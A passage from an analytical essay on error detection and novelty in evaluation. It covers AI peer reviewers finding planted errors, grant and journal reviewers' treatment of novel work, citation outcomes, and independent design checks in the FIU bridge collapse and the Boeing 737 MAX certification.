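The AI systems missed many errors because they never made the relevant check. Alharbi added an instruction to compare the abstract with the results and the figures with their descriptions, and detection rose from 12% to 22%. Claude Code caught 29% of the astrophysics errors when given a one-sentence request for a referee report, and it wrote no programs to check anything. With detailed instructions, the same model with the same tools wrote 21 multi-line programs and caught 61%. The code reviewers who skimmed large changes may have missed errors for a similar reason.

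None of these studies gave the altered papers to human referees. A model that finds 71 of 100 errors in psychology papers isn't necessarily better than a BMJ referee who finds three of nine in a clinical trial, because the errors and the instructions differ.

### Flaws that span several passages

Some planted errors are visible in a single sentence, while others appear only when the reviewer compares two parts of the paper, like the delocalized bugs in code review. Alharbi's error types allow a rough comparison:

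- In one type, a sentence contradicts itself, for example by calling a result significant and then giving a p-value of 0.08, when the usual threshold is 0.05. Pixtral-Large caught about 70% of these, and Qwen caught 17–28%.
- In another, a number in the abstract or introduction conflicts with the same number in the results, such as a 2.5-fold speed-up that is 2.25-fold later on. Pixtral-Large caught 20–36%, and Qwen caught 1–3%.
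- In a third, the text reverses a trend, for example by claiming that accuracy gets worse with depth when the tables show it improving. Neither model caught any.

This fits the pattern in code review, where reviewers were especially bad at relating distant parts of a large change. But the error involving a p-value of 0.08 also breaks a rule taught in introductory statistics courses, so the models may have caught it because the rule was familiar rather than because the error was all in one place. Distance also doesn't explain why Pixtral-Large caught a fair number of conflicting numbers but no reversed trends, since finding either requires comparing passages.

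More capable systems seem to have much less trouble with conflicting numbers. The numerical errors in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* included mismatches between the abstract and the body of the paper, and the systems in the table caught 80–91% of all numerical errors. Being able to run programs, which can reliably add up a column or compare two values, helped in astrophysics. There, Claude Code caught 12 percentage points more of the numerical errors and 16 points more of the mathematical ones than the same model did without tools.

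The same benchmark graded its errors as subtle, clear or blatant, and the strongest systems still caught 57–73% of the subtle ones. The grades measure how glaring an error is once someone looks at it, not complexity in the sense of how many parts of the paper the reviewer has to connect. A subtle numerical error was a small difference between the abstract and the body, which takes a comparison to find, while a blatant one could be a set of percentages that add up to more than 100, which a reader can see in one place. Among general errors, a typo counted as subtle and a contradiction between the abstract and the body counted as blatant, so there the blatant error was the one that took a comparison to find.

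### Missing information

Seven of the 100 errors in the psychology papers were missed by every system. In all seven, the experimenter had deleted something the paper needed instead of inserting a mistake. In one paper, he removed the statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and had reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the ones that worked, so a careful referee would ask about this.

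An omission leaves nothing on the page to make a reviewer suspicious, as an ordinary error can, so the reviewer has to know what a complete paper would contain and check for each item. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* cites an earlier benchmark, AbsenceBench, in which language models did badly at identifying deleted passages even when they were given both the edited document and the original, which reviewers never have.

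Human referees miss omissions too. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. These omissions occurred naturally, so the low rate doesn't depend on how an experimenter chose to plant them. Cochrane found that emails reminding reviewers to use a checklist of what a paper should report probably have little or no effect on how complete the reporting is. Making reviewers go through the list item by item might still help, and that is easier to enforce with software than with unpaid referees.

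Omissions are hard to detect for a reason other than complexity. A sentence missing from a short, simple paper may be harder to notice than a contradiction between two sections of a long one. A complex paper probably gives authors more to leave out and reviewers more to look for, but none of these studies compared omissions in simple and complex papers.

### Pooling several reviewers

No single system caught more than 71 of the errors in the psychology papers, but together they caught 93. The general-purpose models missed different errors, so they caught 91 between them, and the two commercial tools added the other two. Running the same model three times found nothing new, since repeated runs of one model tend to miss the same errors.

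This kind of pooling counts an error as caught even if only one of eleven reviewers notices it, whereas a majority vote would miss it. Adding reviewers helps least with the flaws that are hardest to find. Three independent reviewers have a 94% chance of catching a flaw between them if each has a 60% chance of noticing it, but only a 27% chance if each has a 10% chance.

The seven errors that nobody caught show that the systems' misses were far from independent. If all 100 errors had been equally hard to find, and each of the eleven systems listed in the results had missed them independently at its own overall rate, the chance of even one error escaping every system would have been less than 2%. Adding more reviewers of the same kind might not help much with those seven.

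Pooling also produces a lot of text to sort through. Those eleven systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper, counting duplicates. Systems that caught more errors tended to make more comments. One version of GPT-5.5 caught 66 planted errors and made 704 comments. Nobody checked whether the comments that didn't identify planted errors were right, so they could include real problems in the original papers as well as false alarms.

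*Auditing AI peer reviewers* did check for false alarms, by running each system on unaltered copies of the papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the complaints were clearly wrong. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30% of the mathematical complaints were wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general complaints. These figures depend on automated judges, and the judge for mathematics was part of Skepthical, one of the competing systems. They also measure the share of complaints that are wrong, not the share of sound papers that a reviewer would reject. Still, they suggest that an author who receives a pooled review should be most sceptical of the mathematical objections.

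### Longer and less familiar papers

None of these trials planted the same errors in simple and complex versions of a paper, which would test whether complexity makes errors harder to find, and none varied how novel the papers were. The closest substitute is the comparison between astrophysics and machine-learning papers in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. The astrophysics papers were longer (a median of 13 pages versus 9) and had more displayed equations (a median of 12 versus 5). GPT-5.5 caught 61% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning, and it did worse in astrophysics on all four types of error.

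This is weak evidence that complexity reduces detection. Claude Code caught 71% of the mathematical errors in both fields, and a slightly larger share of the numerical errors in astrophysics than in machine learning. Different models also planted the errors in the two sets of papers, so the astrophysics errors may have been harder to catch.

The citation errors give better evidence about familiarity, because a reviewer must either know the cited work or look it up to find one. GPT-5.5 caught 18% of them in astrophysics and 58% in machine learning, while Skepthical, which reads the cited papers, caught 47% and 53%. Part of GPT-5.5's gap arose because general knowledge of the field was enough to detect 14 of the 45 machine-learning errors, compared with 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. But models working without the cited papers also did better in machine learning on errors that should have required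 reading the source, apparently because they knew that literature better.

The astrophysics papers were at a greater intellectual distance from the models, and access to the sources made up for some of it. Claude Code had the same access to the papers online but never downloaded one. Looking up sources helps with unfamiliarity only when somebody has already written down the relevant knowledge, which may not be true for a highly novel paper.

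## Peer review of unconventional research

Most of the evidence on how evaluators treat novel work comes from studies of which grant proposals get high scores and which manuscripts journals accept, rather than from tests with planted errors. Scores and acceptance decisions show how evaluators judged the work, but a low score is an error only if the work deserved better. If evaluators give novel work lower scores, they may be raising more false alarms, or they may be right that the work is less promising.

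### A grant competition with random assignment

Boudreau and colleagues ran their experiment in a real grant competition at a US medical school. An open call for ideas about endocrine-related disease drew 150 single-author proposals, which averaged about six pages and set out hypotheses and approaches. The best won a cash prize and shaped a later round of funding.

The evaluators were 142 accomplished medical researchers from the same university. About a third had published on this type of disease, another third had a co-author who had, and the rest had no link to it. Each evaluator scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for their likely impact on patients, care or research, for a total of 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them. Because assignment was random, specialists weren't more likely to get the hardest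 proposals, as they might be in an ordinary competition.

To measure novelty and intellectual distance, the researchers hired a librarian to label each proposal with terms from the standard vocabulary for indexing medical papers. Intellectual distance was the mismatch between a proposal's terms and those attached to the evaluator's own publications. Novelty was the share of a proposal's pairs of terms that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of about 21 million papers. The average proposal had about 12 terms, and 12 terms form 66 pairs.

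Evaluators were harsher on proposals close to their own expertise. The closest evaluators scored proposals about 1.1 points lower than the most distant evaluators did, or 0.9 points lower after adjusting for some evaluators' generally higher scores. The effect is large because scores typically varied by only 1.7 points once the researchers removed the average differences between proposals and between evaluators.

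Boudreau and colleagues also estimated that evaluators scored the most novel proposals 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after adjusting for topic, format and the author's publication record. A little novelty raised scores, and most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals.

The result for novelty is much less secure than the one for distance. Without adjustments, the difference was only 0.25 points and could easily be chance. The adjustments made the estimate ten times larger, so it depends heavily on whether they were the right ones. Boudreau and colleagues argue that they capture nearly everything that matters about a proposal, and adding more barely changed the estimate. The adjusted analysis also covers only 689 of the 2,130 pairs, because the necessary information was available only for authors at the host university. Since about 14 people scored each proposal,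 those pairs represent only about 50 proposals.

### Noise, private interest or limited understanding

Boudreau and colleagues considered three explanations. The first was noise, which would spread scores out without changing their average. Scores were noisy overall, since differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation, but they were no more spread out when a proposal was novel or far from the evaluator's field. Average scores, however, changed with both novelty and distance. Another explanation was that evaluators marked proposals down for being uncertain. That would account for the penalty for novelty, but it would also lead distant evaluators to give lower scores, and they gave higher ones.

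Evaluators might also have marked down closer proposals out of private interest, to hold back competitors. If so, they should have been harshest on proposals that were both novel and close to their own work. The researchers found no extra penalty for that combination, but the estimate had a margin of error of about two points either way, so they could have missed a substantial one. Better evidence against private interest is that almost all evaluators were harsher on closer proposals, and that scores fell steadily as proposals got closer instead of dropping suddenly for direct competitors. The effect of distance also didn't vary detectably with the evaluator's seniority or gender.

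The researchers favoured the third explanation, that evaluators' understanding is limited. Any scientist may be able to see a proposal's merits, while it takes a specialist to see that a method won't work, so distant evaluators would miss more of the problems. With a highly novel proposal, even the closest specialist has to rely on knowledge that may not apply, and may misread the idea. This explanation fits both results, but partly because it is flexible. It could also have explained specialists giving close proposals higher scores, on the assumption that they saw hidden merits.

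If the explanation is right, distance and novelty cause opposite errors. Evaluators who are far from a proposal miss its flaws, while all evaluators wrongly find flaws in highly novel work. Adding more evaluators would fix neither problem, because both are biases. The choice of evaluators strongly affected the rankings in this competition. When the researchers ranked the 150 proposals by the closest evaluator's score instead of the average score, proposals moved by 32 places on average, compared with about 50 for two unrelated rankings.

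Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that highly novel proposals might really be worse on average. They reply that the true quality of novel proposals should also vary more, so accurate scores would be more spread out, but the actual scores weren't. This isn't convincing, because evaluators score a project before anyone knows how it will turn out. Lottery tickets have very different payoffs, but before the draw they are all worth the same. Evaluators who correctly judged the average prospects of risky projects could likewise give them all similar, low scores.

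*Peer review* (2022), an experiment, suggests one way that novel proposals could lose points. Reviewers scored proposals using mock comments in which the researchers had varied the risks and weaknesses. The risks predicted scores more strongly than the strengths did. Novel proposals usually carry more risk, so this would lower their scores, but giving weight to a real risk isn't in itself a mistake.

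Some people have suggested that funders should favour proposals that divide reviewers. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, showed biomedical researchers real project abstracts with invented panel scores and asked which projects they would fund. Participants were willing to accept a slightly lower average score in exchange for more disagreement, especially when the project was close to their own field. Carson and colleagues estimate that using the preferences of these closer experts would change about 10% of funding decisions. But favouring disagreement would help novel projects in particular only if reviewers disagreed more about them, and Boudreau and colleagues did not find this in their experiment.

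### Finished papers at 49 journals

Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, found that journals accepted novel papers more often than other papers. They analysed about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and to 47 physical-science journals.

A manuscript's novelty score depended on the most unusual pairs of journals it cited, meaning pairs that almost never appear in the same reference list. A separate conventionality score depended on its typical pair. A manuscript could therefore score high on both if it cited a few unusual pairs but mostly common ones.

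The average acceptance rate was 32%. The most novel fifth of manuscripts had a rate 5.9 percentage points higher than the least novel fifth, and the most conventional fifth had a rate 19.9 points higher than the least conventional fifth. Manuscripts that were both novel and conventional generally did best, although *Cell* was an exception and accepted less conventional work more often. Reviewers disagreed about as much over novel manuscripts as over others.

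The preference for novelty came mostly from editors. In the combined data, reviewers' recommendations had little relation to novelty, although reviewers for the physical-science journals somewhat favoured it. Editors were more likely to send novel manuscripts out for review. Among manuscripts with equally positive reviews, they accepted the most novel fifth 7 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. At *Cell*, the gap was 18 points.

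Teplitskiy and colleagues conclude that editors favour novelty even when papers are of similar quality, but they measured quality mainly by the reviewers' recommendations. If reviewers undervalue novel papers, a novel paper with the same reviews as a conventional one is probably better, and the editors may have been correcting the reviewers' mistake. The data can't distinguish this from a preference for novelty itself.

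The data are also missing many rejected manuscripts. Teplitskiy and colleagues usually needed the published version of a paper to calculate its novelty, so they left out rejected manuscripts that they couldn't trace to a later publication. They excluded about half of the manuscripts that *Cell* rejected, but only 5% of those it accepted. Suppose editors have no preference and accept 200 of 1,000 novel manuscripts and 200 of 1,000 conventional ones. If researchers can trace 50% of the conventional rejects but only 40% of the novel ones, the acceptance rates in their data will be 33% for conventional manuscripts and 38% for novel ones. That gap is almost as large as the one Teplitskiy and colleagues found. They consider a severe distortion unlikely, partly because novelty also predicted acceptance in a subset of *Cell* submissions for which they had the original manuscripts.

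How authors describe their work may also affect how reviewers judge its novelty. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, studied 15,328 papers in *Nature Communications* and their published reviews. When authors promoted their contributions more strongly, reviewers' disagreement about novelty changed for moderately novel papers, but almost not at all for papers with very high or very low novelty. The study included only published papers, so it doesn't show what happens with rejected ones.

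### Why proposals and papers fare differently

Evaluators have to judge a proposal before there are results, whereas a finished paper includes them. Teplitskiy and colleagues think a model by Gross and Bergstrom gives a compelling account of why this difference matters. Suppose scientists think one hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true and another has an 80% chance. Evaluators of proposals should expect the first project to fail, which is a good reason to prefer the second. But if both projects succeed, the first paper is far more informative because it overturns what people believed. Evaluators who make no errors could therefore reject novel proposals and still welcome novel papers.

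Teplitskiy said in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Journal editors, reviewers don’t show bias against novelty* (2022) that evaluators may still disfavour novel ideas at earlier stages, when it is less clear whether the ideas will work. Neither study followed the same ideas from proposal to publication, which would test this directly.

The studies also differed in who made the judgments. The scientists in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment had a role more like a journal reviewer's than an editor's, and journal reviewers were mostly neutral about novelty. The conflict is therefore between a penalty for novelty and rough neutrality, a smaller gap than the one between the headline results.

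Much of the remaining conflict may come from how the researchers measured novelty. Boudreau and colleagues measured the share of a proposal's combinations that were new, so a proposal had to be unusual throughout to get a high novelty score. Teplitskiy and colleagues' measure depended on a paper's most unusual combinations, so a paper could get a high novelty score with just a few. The nearest equivalent to a highly novel proposal in the journal data may be a paper with low conventionality, and journals other than *Cell* tended to reject those. Journals were also less likely to accept papers that cited a wide range of journals. Boudreau and colleagues found that a small amount of novelty raised evaluators' scores. Both sets of results are consistent with evaluators who like a new idea in a familiar setting but give low marks to work that is unfamiliar throughout.

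Both measures also leave out some kinds of novelty. A new instrument or an unexpected observation can transform a field without combining topics or journals in a new way.

### Citations over fifteen years

Later citations offer some evidence about whether novel work deserves better treatment. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) tracked citations for 15 years to about 660,000 papers published in 2001. It counted a paper as novel if it cited two journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together, and gave it a higher score if those journals had little in common. By this standard, 11% of papers were novel, and the top 1% in each field were classed as highly novel.

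Highly novel papers had 57% higher odds than other papers of ending up among the most-cited 1% in their field, a chance of roughly 1.6% instead of 1%. Their odds of ending up in the least-cited tenth were also about 15% higher. An evaluator who rejected a highly novel paper would therefore be more likely to turn away a breakthrough than one who rejected an ordinary paper, though the chance would still be small.

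Over the first two years after publication, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited. They had an advantage from the fourth year, and it kept growing. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to gain an advantage. Highly novel papers had 95% higher odds of being among the papers that other fields cited most, but no significant advantage in their own field.

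This makes it hard to check evaluators against outcomes. A funder that compared its panel's scores with citations after two years could conclude that the panel was right to mark down novel work, but after ten years it might conclude the opposite. A panel drawn entirely from a paper's field might correctly predict how that field will receive the paper and still miss most of its value.

Teplitskiy and colleagues' data do not show the same delay. Novel papers in their sample had more citations than less novel ones after one year. In the smaller set of papers with five years of data, novel papers had fewer citations, but that result changed with the adjustments the researchers used. The two studies covered different journals and measured novelty differently, so neither establishes how long an evaluator should wait before judging a novel paper's impact.

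Wang and colleagues also found that highly novel papers appeared in journals with impact factors about 17% lower than those of the journals that published comparable papers. (A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations to its recent articles.) They interpret this as a sign that leading journals resist novel work. But their data include only published papers and don't show where the authors first submitted them. Some authors may have expected rejection and submitted straight to a less prominent journal.

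Citations show whether other researchers used a paper, how soon and in which fields. They don't show whether it was correct, since researchers also cite work to criticise it. Citation counts also depend partly on the editorial decision being tested, because papers in leading journals get more readers. If two papers are equally good and editors accept only one, the accepted paper may get more citations, which would make the editors' choice look right.

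Carson and colleagues say the ideal way to compare methods of using reviewers' scores would be to assign grant applications to the methods at random and follow the results for many years, but they consider this politically infeasible. To measure false alarms, a funder would also have to support some projects that evaluators had rejected.

### Review scores and disruptive papers

Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, compared review scores from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, with the papers' later influence. ICLR publishes review scores and decisions even for rejected papers, giving researchers a more complete record than most journals provide.

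Huang's main measure was disruptiveness, or how much a paper changed the direction of later research. A computer model used citation links to place each paper twice, once according to the earlier work it built on and once according to the later work that built on it. A paper was disruptive if the two positions were far apart. Disruptiveness differs from novelty, because a novel paper that nobody builds on isn't disruptive.

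Among 8,586 accepted papers, average review scores had almost no correlation with later disruptiveness (−0.003). Accepted and rejected papers were about equally disruptive on average, and 10.3% of rejected papers were in the top tenth for disruptiveness, compared with 9.5% of accepted ones.

This is evidence that reviewers can't identify disruptive papers in advance, but it isn't evidence that they penalise them. If they did, the correlation would be clearly negative. There are also several reasons why Huang might have missed a real relationship:

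- Accepted papers tend to have similar scores, which makes any correlation among them smaller. The comparison with rejected papers avoids this problem, but it leaves out many that never appeared elsewhere.
- Review scores are noisy. Huang cites an experiment at another machine-learning conference in which two committees reviewed the same 166 papers and reached different decisions on about a quarter of them.
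- The analysis counts only citations between ICLR papers. Wang and colleagues found that the advantage of highly novel papers came from other fields, and this measure would miss that kind of influence.
- The measure is imperfect. It does well at picking out highly cited papers, but it put one prize-winning paper on generative models at only the 26th percentile.

Huang also reports that reviewers undervalued papers that connected separate topics. On average, these papers ranked 15 percentile points higher on disruptiveness than on review scores. But Huang identified them partly by their later citations. Papers chosen for their later influence will tend to rank higher on influence than on earlier review scores, even if reviewers had no bias against them.

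Huang doesn't conclude that peer review at the conference has failed. Reviewers there may be selecting for rigour, immediate contribution and fit with the conference, and a paper can do well on all of these without changing the direction of its field.

### AI reviewers

AI reviewers differ widely in how often they call work novel. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, one system called the work novel in 83% of its claims about novelty and another in 41%, compared with 62% for human reviewers.

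It is harder to establish which reviewers are right. *PRISM* checks reviewers' claims against earlier papers that it retrieves. A claim that an idea is new passes as long as the search finds nothing similar, but a claim that it is old passes only if the search finds a particular paper that anticipated it. The benchmark therefore favours reviewers who agree that work is novel, and the system that agreed most often got the highest score, ahead of the humans.

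Some AI reviewers may be repeating what authors say about their own work. *NovBench* (2026) found that two models, GPT-4o and a specialised reviewing model, identified papers' main claims to novelty but based their praise almost entirely on the authors' descriptions. They also exaggerated the contributions and often missed some when a paper had several. Current models may do better, as they are much stronger than GPT-4o.

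A reviewer can also recognise that a paper is novel without giving it a high score. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) cites research in which language models put technical soundness ahead of novelty. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared reviews by three language models with human reviews of 300 ICLR submissions. Human reviewers rated the papers chosen for talks higher than those accepted as posters, but none of the models did. The OpenAI and Anthropic models rated the papers chosen for talks lower than the humans did. This suggests the models had trouble recognising the papers that people considered outstanding, although those weren't necessarily the most novel.

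Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, compared nine open-weight models with human reviewers. The models were very generous, with average scores between 7.6 and 9.0 out of 10, and they overrated the papers that humans liked least by about 5 points. For a smaller set of papers, the researchers also had data on later influence:

| Correlation of review scores with | Human reviewers | gpt-oss-120b |
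|---|---|---|
| Citations after five years | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Disruptiveness | −0.09 | −0.21 |

The model's scores correlated slightly better with citations than the human scores did, but they also had a stronger negative correlation with disruptiveness. All of these correlations are weak, and the model's training data may have included the papers or later work that cited them. Akella and colleagues also report correlations with novelty. But low values on the scale they used normally mean more novelty, and they don't say whether they reversed it, so it's unclear whether scores rose or fell with novelty.

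Zhang, Zhang and Ji (2025) found a similar trade-off in *From Replication to Redesign*, where language models compared papers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. This method was much better at identifying high-impact papers, but the papers it selected covered less novel topics. This may be because highly novel papers are less likely to be among the most cited in their first few years, as Wang and colleagues found. Training an AI reviewer to predict early citations could therefore teach it to mark down novel work, which would improve its measured accuracy.

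## Engineering design checks on unusual bridges and aircraft

In an independent design check, engineers who took no part in a design examine it for mistakes. Whether a bridge can carry its own weight has a definite answer, and engineers try to work it out before construction. By contrast, it can take years to learn whether a novel research proposal deserved its low score, and people may still disagree then.

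Much of the work is comparing the design with a code, a rulebook that reflects experience with earlier structures. Under the main US bridge code, from the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), engineers calculate the force each part must withstand (its demand) and the force it can withstand (its capacity). They then add a safety margin, usually by multiplying loads by factors above 1 and capacities by factors below 1. A part passes if its reduced capacity is at least as large as the increased demand. The code also specifies which loads to combine. One standard combination includes 1.25 times the structure's expected weight and 1.75 times the expected weight of pedestrians.

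Experienced engineers also have a sense of what a typical answer looks like. STRUCTURE magazine's *Quick Methods for Finding Errors* (2014) describes ten checks based on interviews with 35 practising structural engineers about how they judge whether their results are reasonable.

Both the design code and the engineer's sense of what result to expect are based on earlier structures. If a structure is unlike those, the code may not cover the way it is most likely to fail, and the checker may not know what result to expect. Florida's transport department tries to allow for this by requiring an independent review of any bridge with a new type of structure, new materials, new construction methods or unusual connections. The reviewer has to verify the design with different software and methods, because going over the designer's calculations could repeat the designer's mistakes.

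### The Florida International University bridge

On March 15, 2018, a pedestrian bridge under construction at Florida International University in Miami fell onto the road below and killed six people. In *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed calculation errors by the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers. An independent reviewer, the firm Louis Berger, had certified the design without finding the errors.

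The bridge was a truss, a framework of straight members that form triangles. Trusses are usually steel, because some members are under tension and concrete is weak in tension. They also usually have a frame on each side. This truss was concrete and had a single row of members down the middle, connecting the deck to a canopy overhead. The members were set at irregular angles to line up with steel pipes that made the bridge look as if it hung from cables. The NTSB found no other design like it.

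The collapse began at the north end, where a diagonal member met the deck. The diagonal pressed down on the deck and also pushed outwards, towards the end of the bridge. Steel bars and friction had to stop the joint from sliding. FIGG made two errors in designing it:

- It underestimated the sliding force. FIGG had four computer models of the bridge and designed the joint from two of them, which put the force below 1,000 kips (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force). Another of its models gave about 2,000. After the collapse, four people at the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) each built a model with different software, and their results ranged from 1,806 to 1,846 kips. The NTSB could not determine why FIGG had ignored its own higher figure.
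- It overestimated the resistance. Friction depends on how hard the diagonal presses the two surfaces together, which depends partly on the bridge's weight. FIGG multiplied that weight by 1.25. Assuming a heavier bridge is cautious when calculating what a joint has to carry, but here it made the joint look stronger. The FHWA recommends a factor of 0.9 for this purpose.

The design had 4.8 square inches of steel crossing the sliding surface. By the NTSB's rough estimate, it needed another 13.

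The second error shows that a routine safe for most calculations can be unsafe in an unusual one. AASHTO's code tells engineers to try a low factor wherever weight helps a structure, but it doesn't repeat the instruction for this kind of joint.

The code had a clearer gap on redundancy, a structure's ability to stay up after one part fails. FIGG treated the bridge as redundant, although losing any member of the single row would bring the bridge down. AASHTO's guidance on redundancy focused on steel bridges and had nothing specific about concrete ones. This gap didn't cause the collapse, because the correct redundancy factor would have raised the calculated demand by only 5%, far too little to make up for the other errors.

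The engineering firm WJE disputed the NTSB's explanation. According to a statement in Equipment World's article *NTSB*, WJE tested full-scale replicas of the joint and concluded that the fundamental cause was the builder's failure to roughen the concrete surface under the diagonal. If so, the reviewer's oversight would matter less, because a design review can't catch a construction mistake. But FIGG's drawings did not specify roughening for this joint, and the NTSB concluded that the joint would have been too weak even if the surface had been roughened.

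### What the reviewer left out

FIGG had planned to have another of its offices review the design and had budgeted nothing for an outside firm. When the state insisted on one, FIGG asked for bids. Louis Berger bid $110,000, and two competitors bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger then cut its price to $61,000 and its schedule from ten weeks to seven, with no written change to the scope of work.

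Its engineer modelled the finished bridge as one structure and calculated the forces in the members. He did not analyse the joints or the separate stages of construction. He later told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints at the start, but that he and the designer had not agreed on the budget and time for it. The firm still certified that the plans met all the requirements, which included checking the bridge at different stages of construction. Florida's manual did not specifically require reviewers to check every joint, and the NTSB concluded that such a requirement, together with a qualified reviewer, might have prevented the collapse.

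The reviewer knew that the joints needed checking and didn't check them, so his miss is not evidence that the joint was too complex to judge. When the FHWA's staff analysed the same joint, the results of their four models agreed to within about 2%, though the staff already knew where the bridge had broken. The reviewer would probably have found a problem if he had looked at the joints, even without modelling the stages of construction, because FIGG's figure of 2,000 kips came from a model of the finished bridge.

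Louis Berger was also unqualified for the job. In 2013, the state rejected its application to work on complex concrete bridges because its engineers lacked the required experience. A processing error later put the firm on the state's online list of qualified companies, and neither FIGG nor the state checked further. The state also agreed to accept the plans at the 90% stage without the reviewer's comments, even though its own manual required them. A qualified firm might have refused to certify the bridge without checking the joints, but it might also have agreed to skip that check for $61,000.

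Novelty may still have contributed indirectly. A thorough review of an unusual bridge takes more work, and fewer firms are qualified to do it. If a reviewer skips the joints of a common type of bridge, the designer has probably used a kind of joint that has held up elsewhere, but this bridge had no such record.

FIGG's own engineers had also checked the calculations, including those for the joints, and may be a better example of evaluators who looked at unusual work and missed what was wrong with it. But they worked for the company that made the design and may have shared the designer's assumptions, so it is hard to attribute their error to novelty alone.

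### How engineers judged the cracks

The joint started to crack nearly three weeks before the collapse. On February 24, workers removing the temporary supports at the casting yard heard a loud crack and found damage where the diagonal met the deck. The cracks grew much worse on March 10, after a crew set the bridge on its permanent supports and loosened steel rods inside the diagonal.

The builder sent FIGG photographs of the cracks and wrote that some were large and worrying. FIGG replied on March 13 that this was "not a safety issue". On the morning of March 15, FIGG's engineer of record, who was legally responsible for the design, inspected the cracks. According to the inspection firm's minutes, he said at a meeting that they looked more significant than in the photographs. He still told the builder, the inspectors, the university and the state that there was no safety concern. The bridge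 collapsed less than five hours after the meeting began.

The cracks in this bridge were more than 40 times as wide as the 0.016 inches that engineers often consider acceptable. Some were 3–4 inches deep, and Florida's specifications generally classify any crack deeper than half an inch as structural. Concrete often cracks harmlessly, and an engineer who has seen many such cracks may be slow to recognise dangerous ones. But the bridge's novelty is a poor excuse for misjudging these cracks, because they clearly exceeded the ordinary limits, which still applied.

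Authority and independence probably mattered more, because the person judging the cracks was responsible for the design and the others at the meeting let his judgment stand. WLRN's *Street Should Have Closed before FIU Bridge Collapse, Feds Say* (2019) reports that federal workplace-safety investigators thought the engineers in charge should have closed the road.

FIGG decided to fix the problem by retightening the rods. The engineer of record reasoned that this needed no independent review because it would return the bridge to an earlier condition, not change the design. The inspectors said they had asked for a review at the meeting. The rods ran along the diagonal, at about 32 degrees to the deck, so tightening them added about 1.6 pounds of outward push for every pound it added to the force holding the joint together. Retightening also couldn't undo the damage to the concrete and steel.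 The bridge fell just after the crew finished.

### The Boeing 737 MAX's trim function

Florida's rules classed the bridge as new and required an extra review. US aviation rules, by contrast, treated the Boeing 737 MAX as a version of the 737, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had first certified in 1967. Boeing applied to amend the existing certificate, so it only had to show that the parts it had changed, and any parts affected by those changes, met the applicable rules.

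One of the changes was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could adjust the aircraft's horizontal tail to push the nose down without pilot action. It used measurements of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel with members from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities. The panel published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

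Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During development, it modified MCAS to also counter the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at low speeds and high angles of attack. The panel's chair, Christopher Hart, described this as a change from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one. But Boeing didn't consistently update its safety assessments or adequately re-examine the assumptions behind the design, so anyone who relied on those assessments was partly evaluating an earlier version of MCAS.

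The evaluation was also fragmented. Boeing presented each change separately, showed that it complied with particular regulations, and did most of its risk and failure analyses on individual changes and subsystems. No document submitted to the FAA evaluated MCAS as a complete function. The panel found it difficult to tell from the extensive paperwork whether Boeing had fully demonstrated compliance. It also observed that a process focused on many small details may give evaluators less opportunity to consider the design as a whole.

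Such a process can miss unchanged parts that a new system depends on. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous generation of the 737, and none of the changes affected them, so the rules didn't require a new assessment. But MCAS depended on them, and both crashes appear to have involved an interaction between MCAS and the sensors. The FAA (2022) later listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue with MCAS, along with repeated commands and the amount of trim the system could apply. The panel recommended that evaluators examine the parts that affect a change as well as those it affects.

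This resembles a delocalized bug in code review, which a reviewer can find only by relating two separate parts of the code. The sensors' long service record made the connection harder to see, because it came from an aircraft in which they were not connected to MCAS.

### Assumptions about pilots

Boeing's safety analysis relied on four basic assumptions. One, which came from FAA guidance, was that if something went wrong, pilots would act immediately to relieve strong forces on the controls, for example by adjusting the trim. The crews in the two crashes did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The panel recommended examining whether the standards for pilots' reaction times, which had worked well for decades, still suit modern aircraft, where one failure can set off several alarms and startle the crew.

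Nobody identified MCAS as needing extra scrutiny of how pilots would interact with it, so no tests were designed for that purpose. Information about MCAS also disappeared from the draft manual for flight crews during certification. As a result, the FAA board responsible for pilot training was not fully aware of the system and couldn't properly judge what pilots needed to learn.

As with the bridge, there were causes besides complexity. The FAA had delegated a high percentage of approvals to Boeing employees acting on its behalf, and the panel heard of signs that some of them faced undue pressure. The FAA office overseeing Boeing may have had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had limited experience with key technical parts of the aircraft. The agency had very few experts on human factors, the study of how people interact with machines. The panel concluded that the FAA knew too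 little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate, though it did not object to delegation itself.

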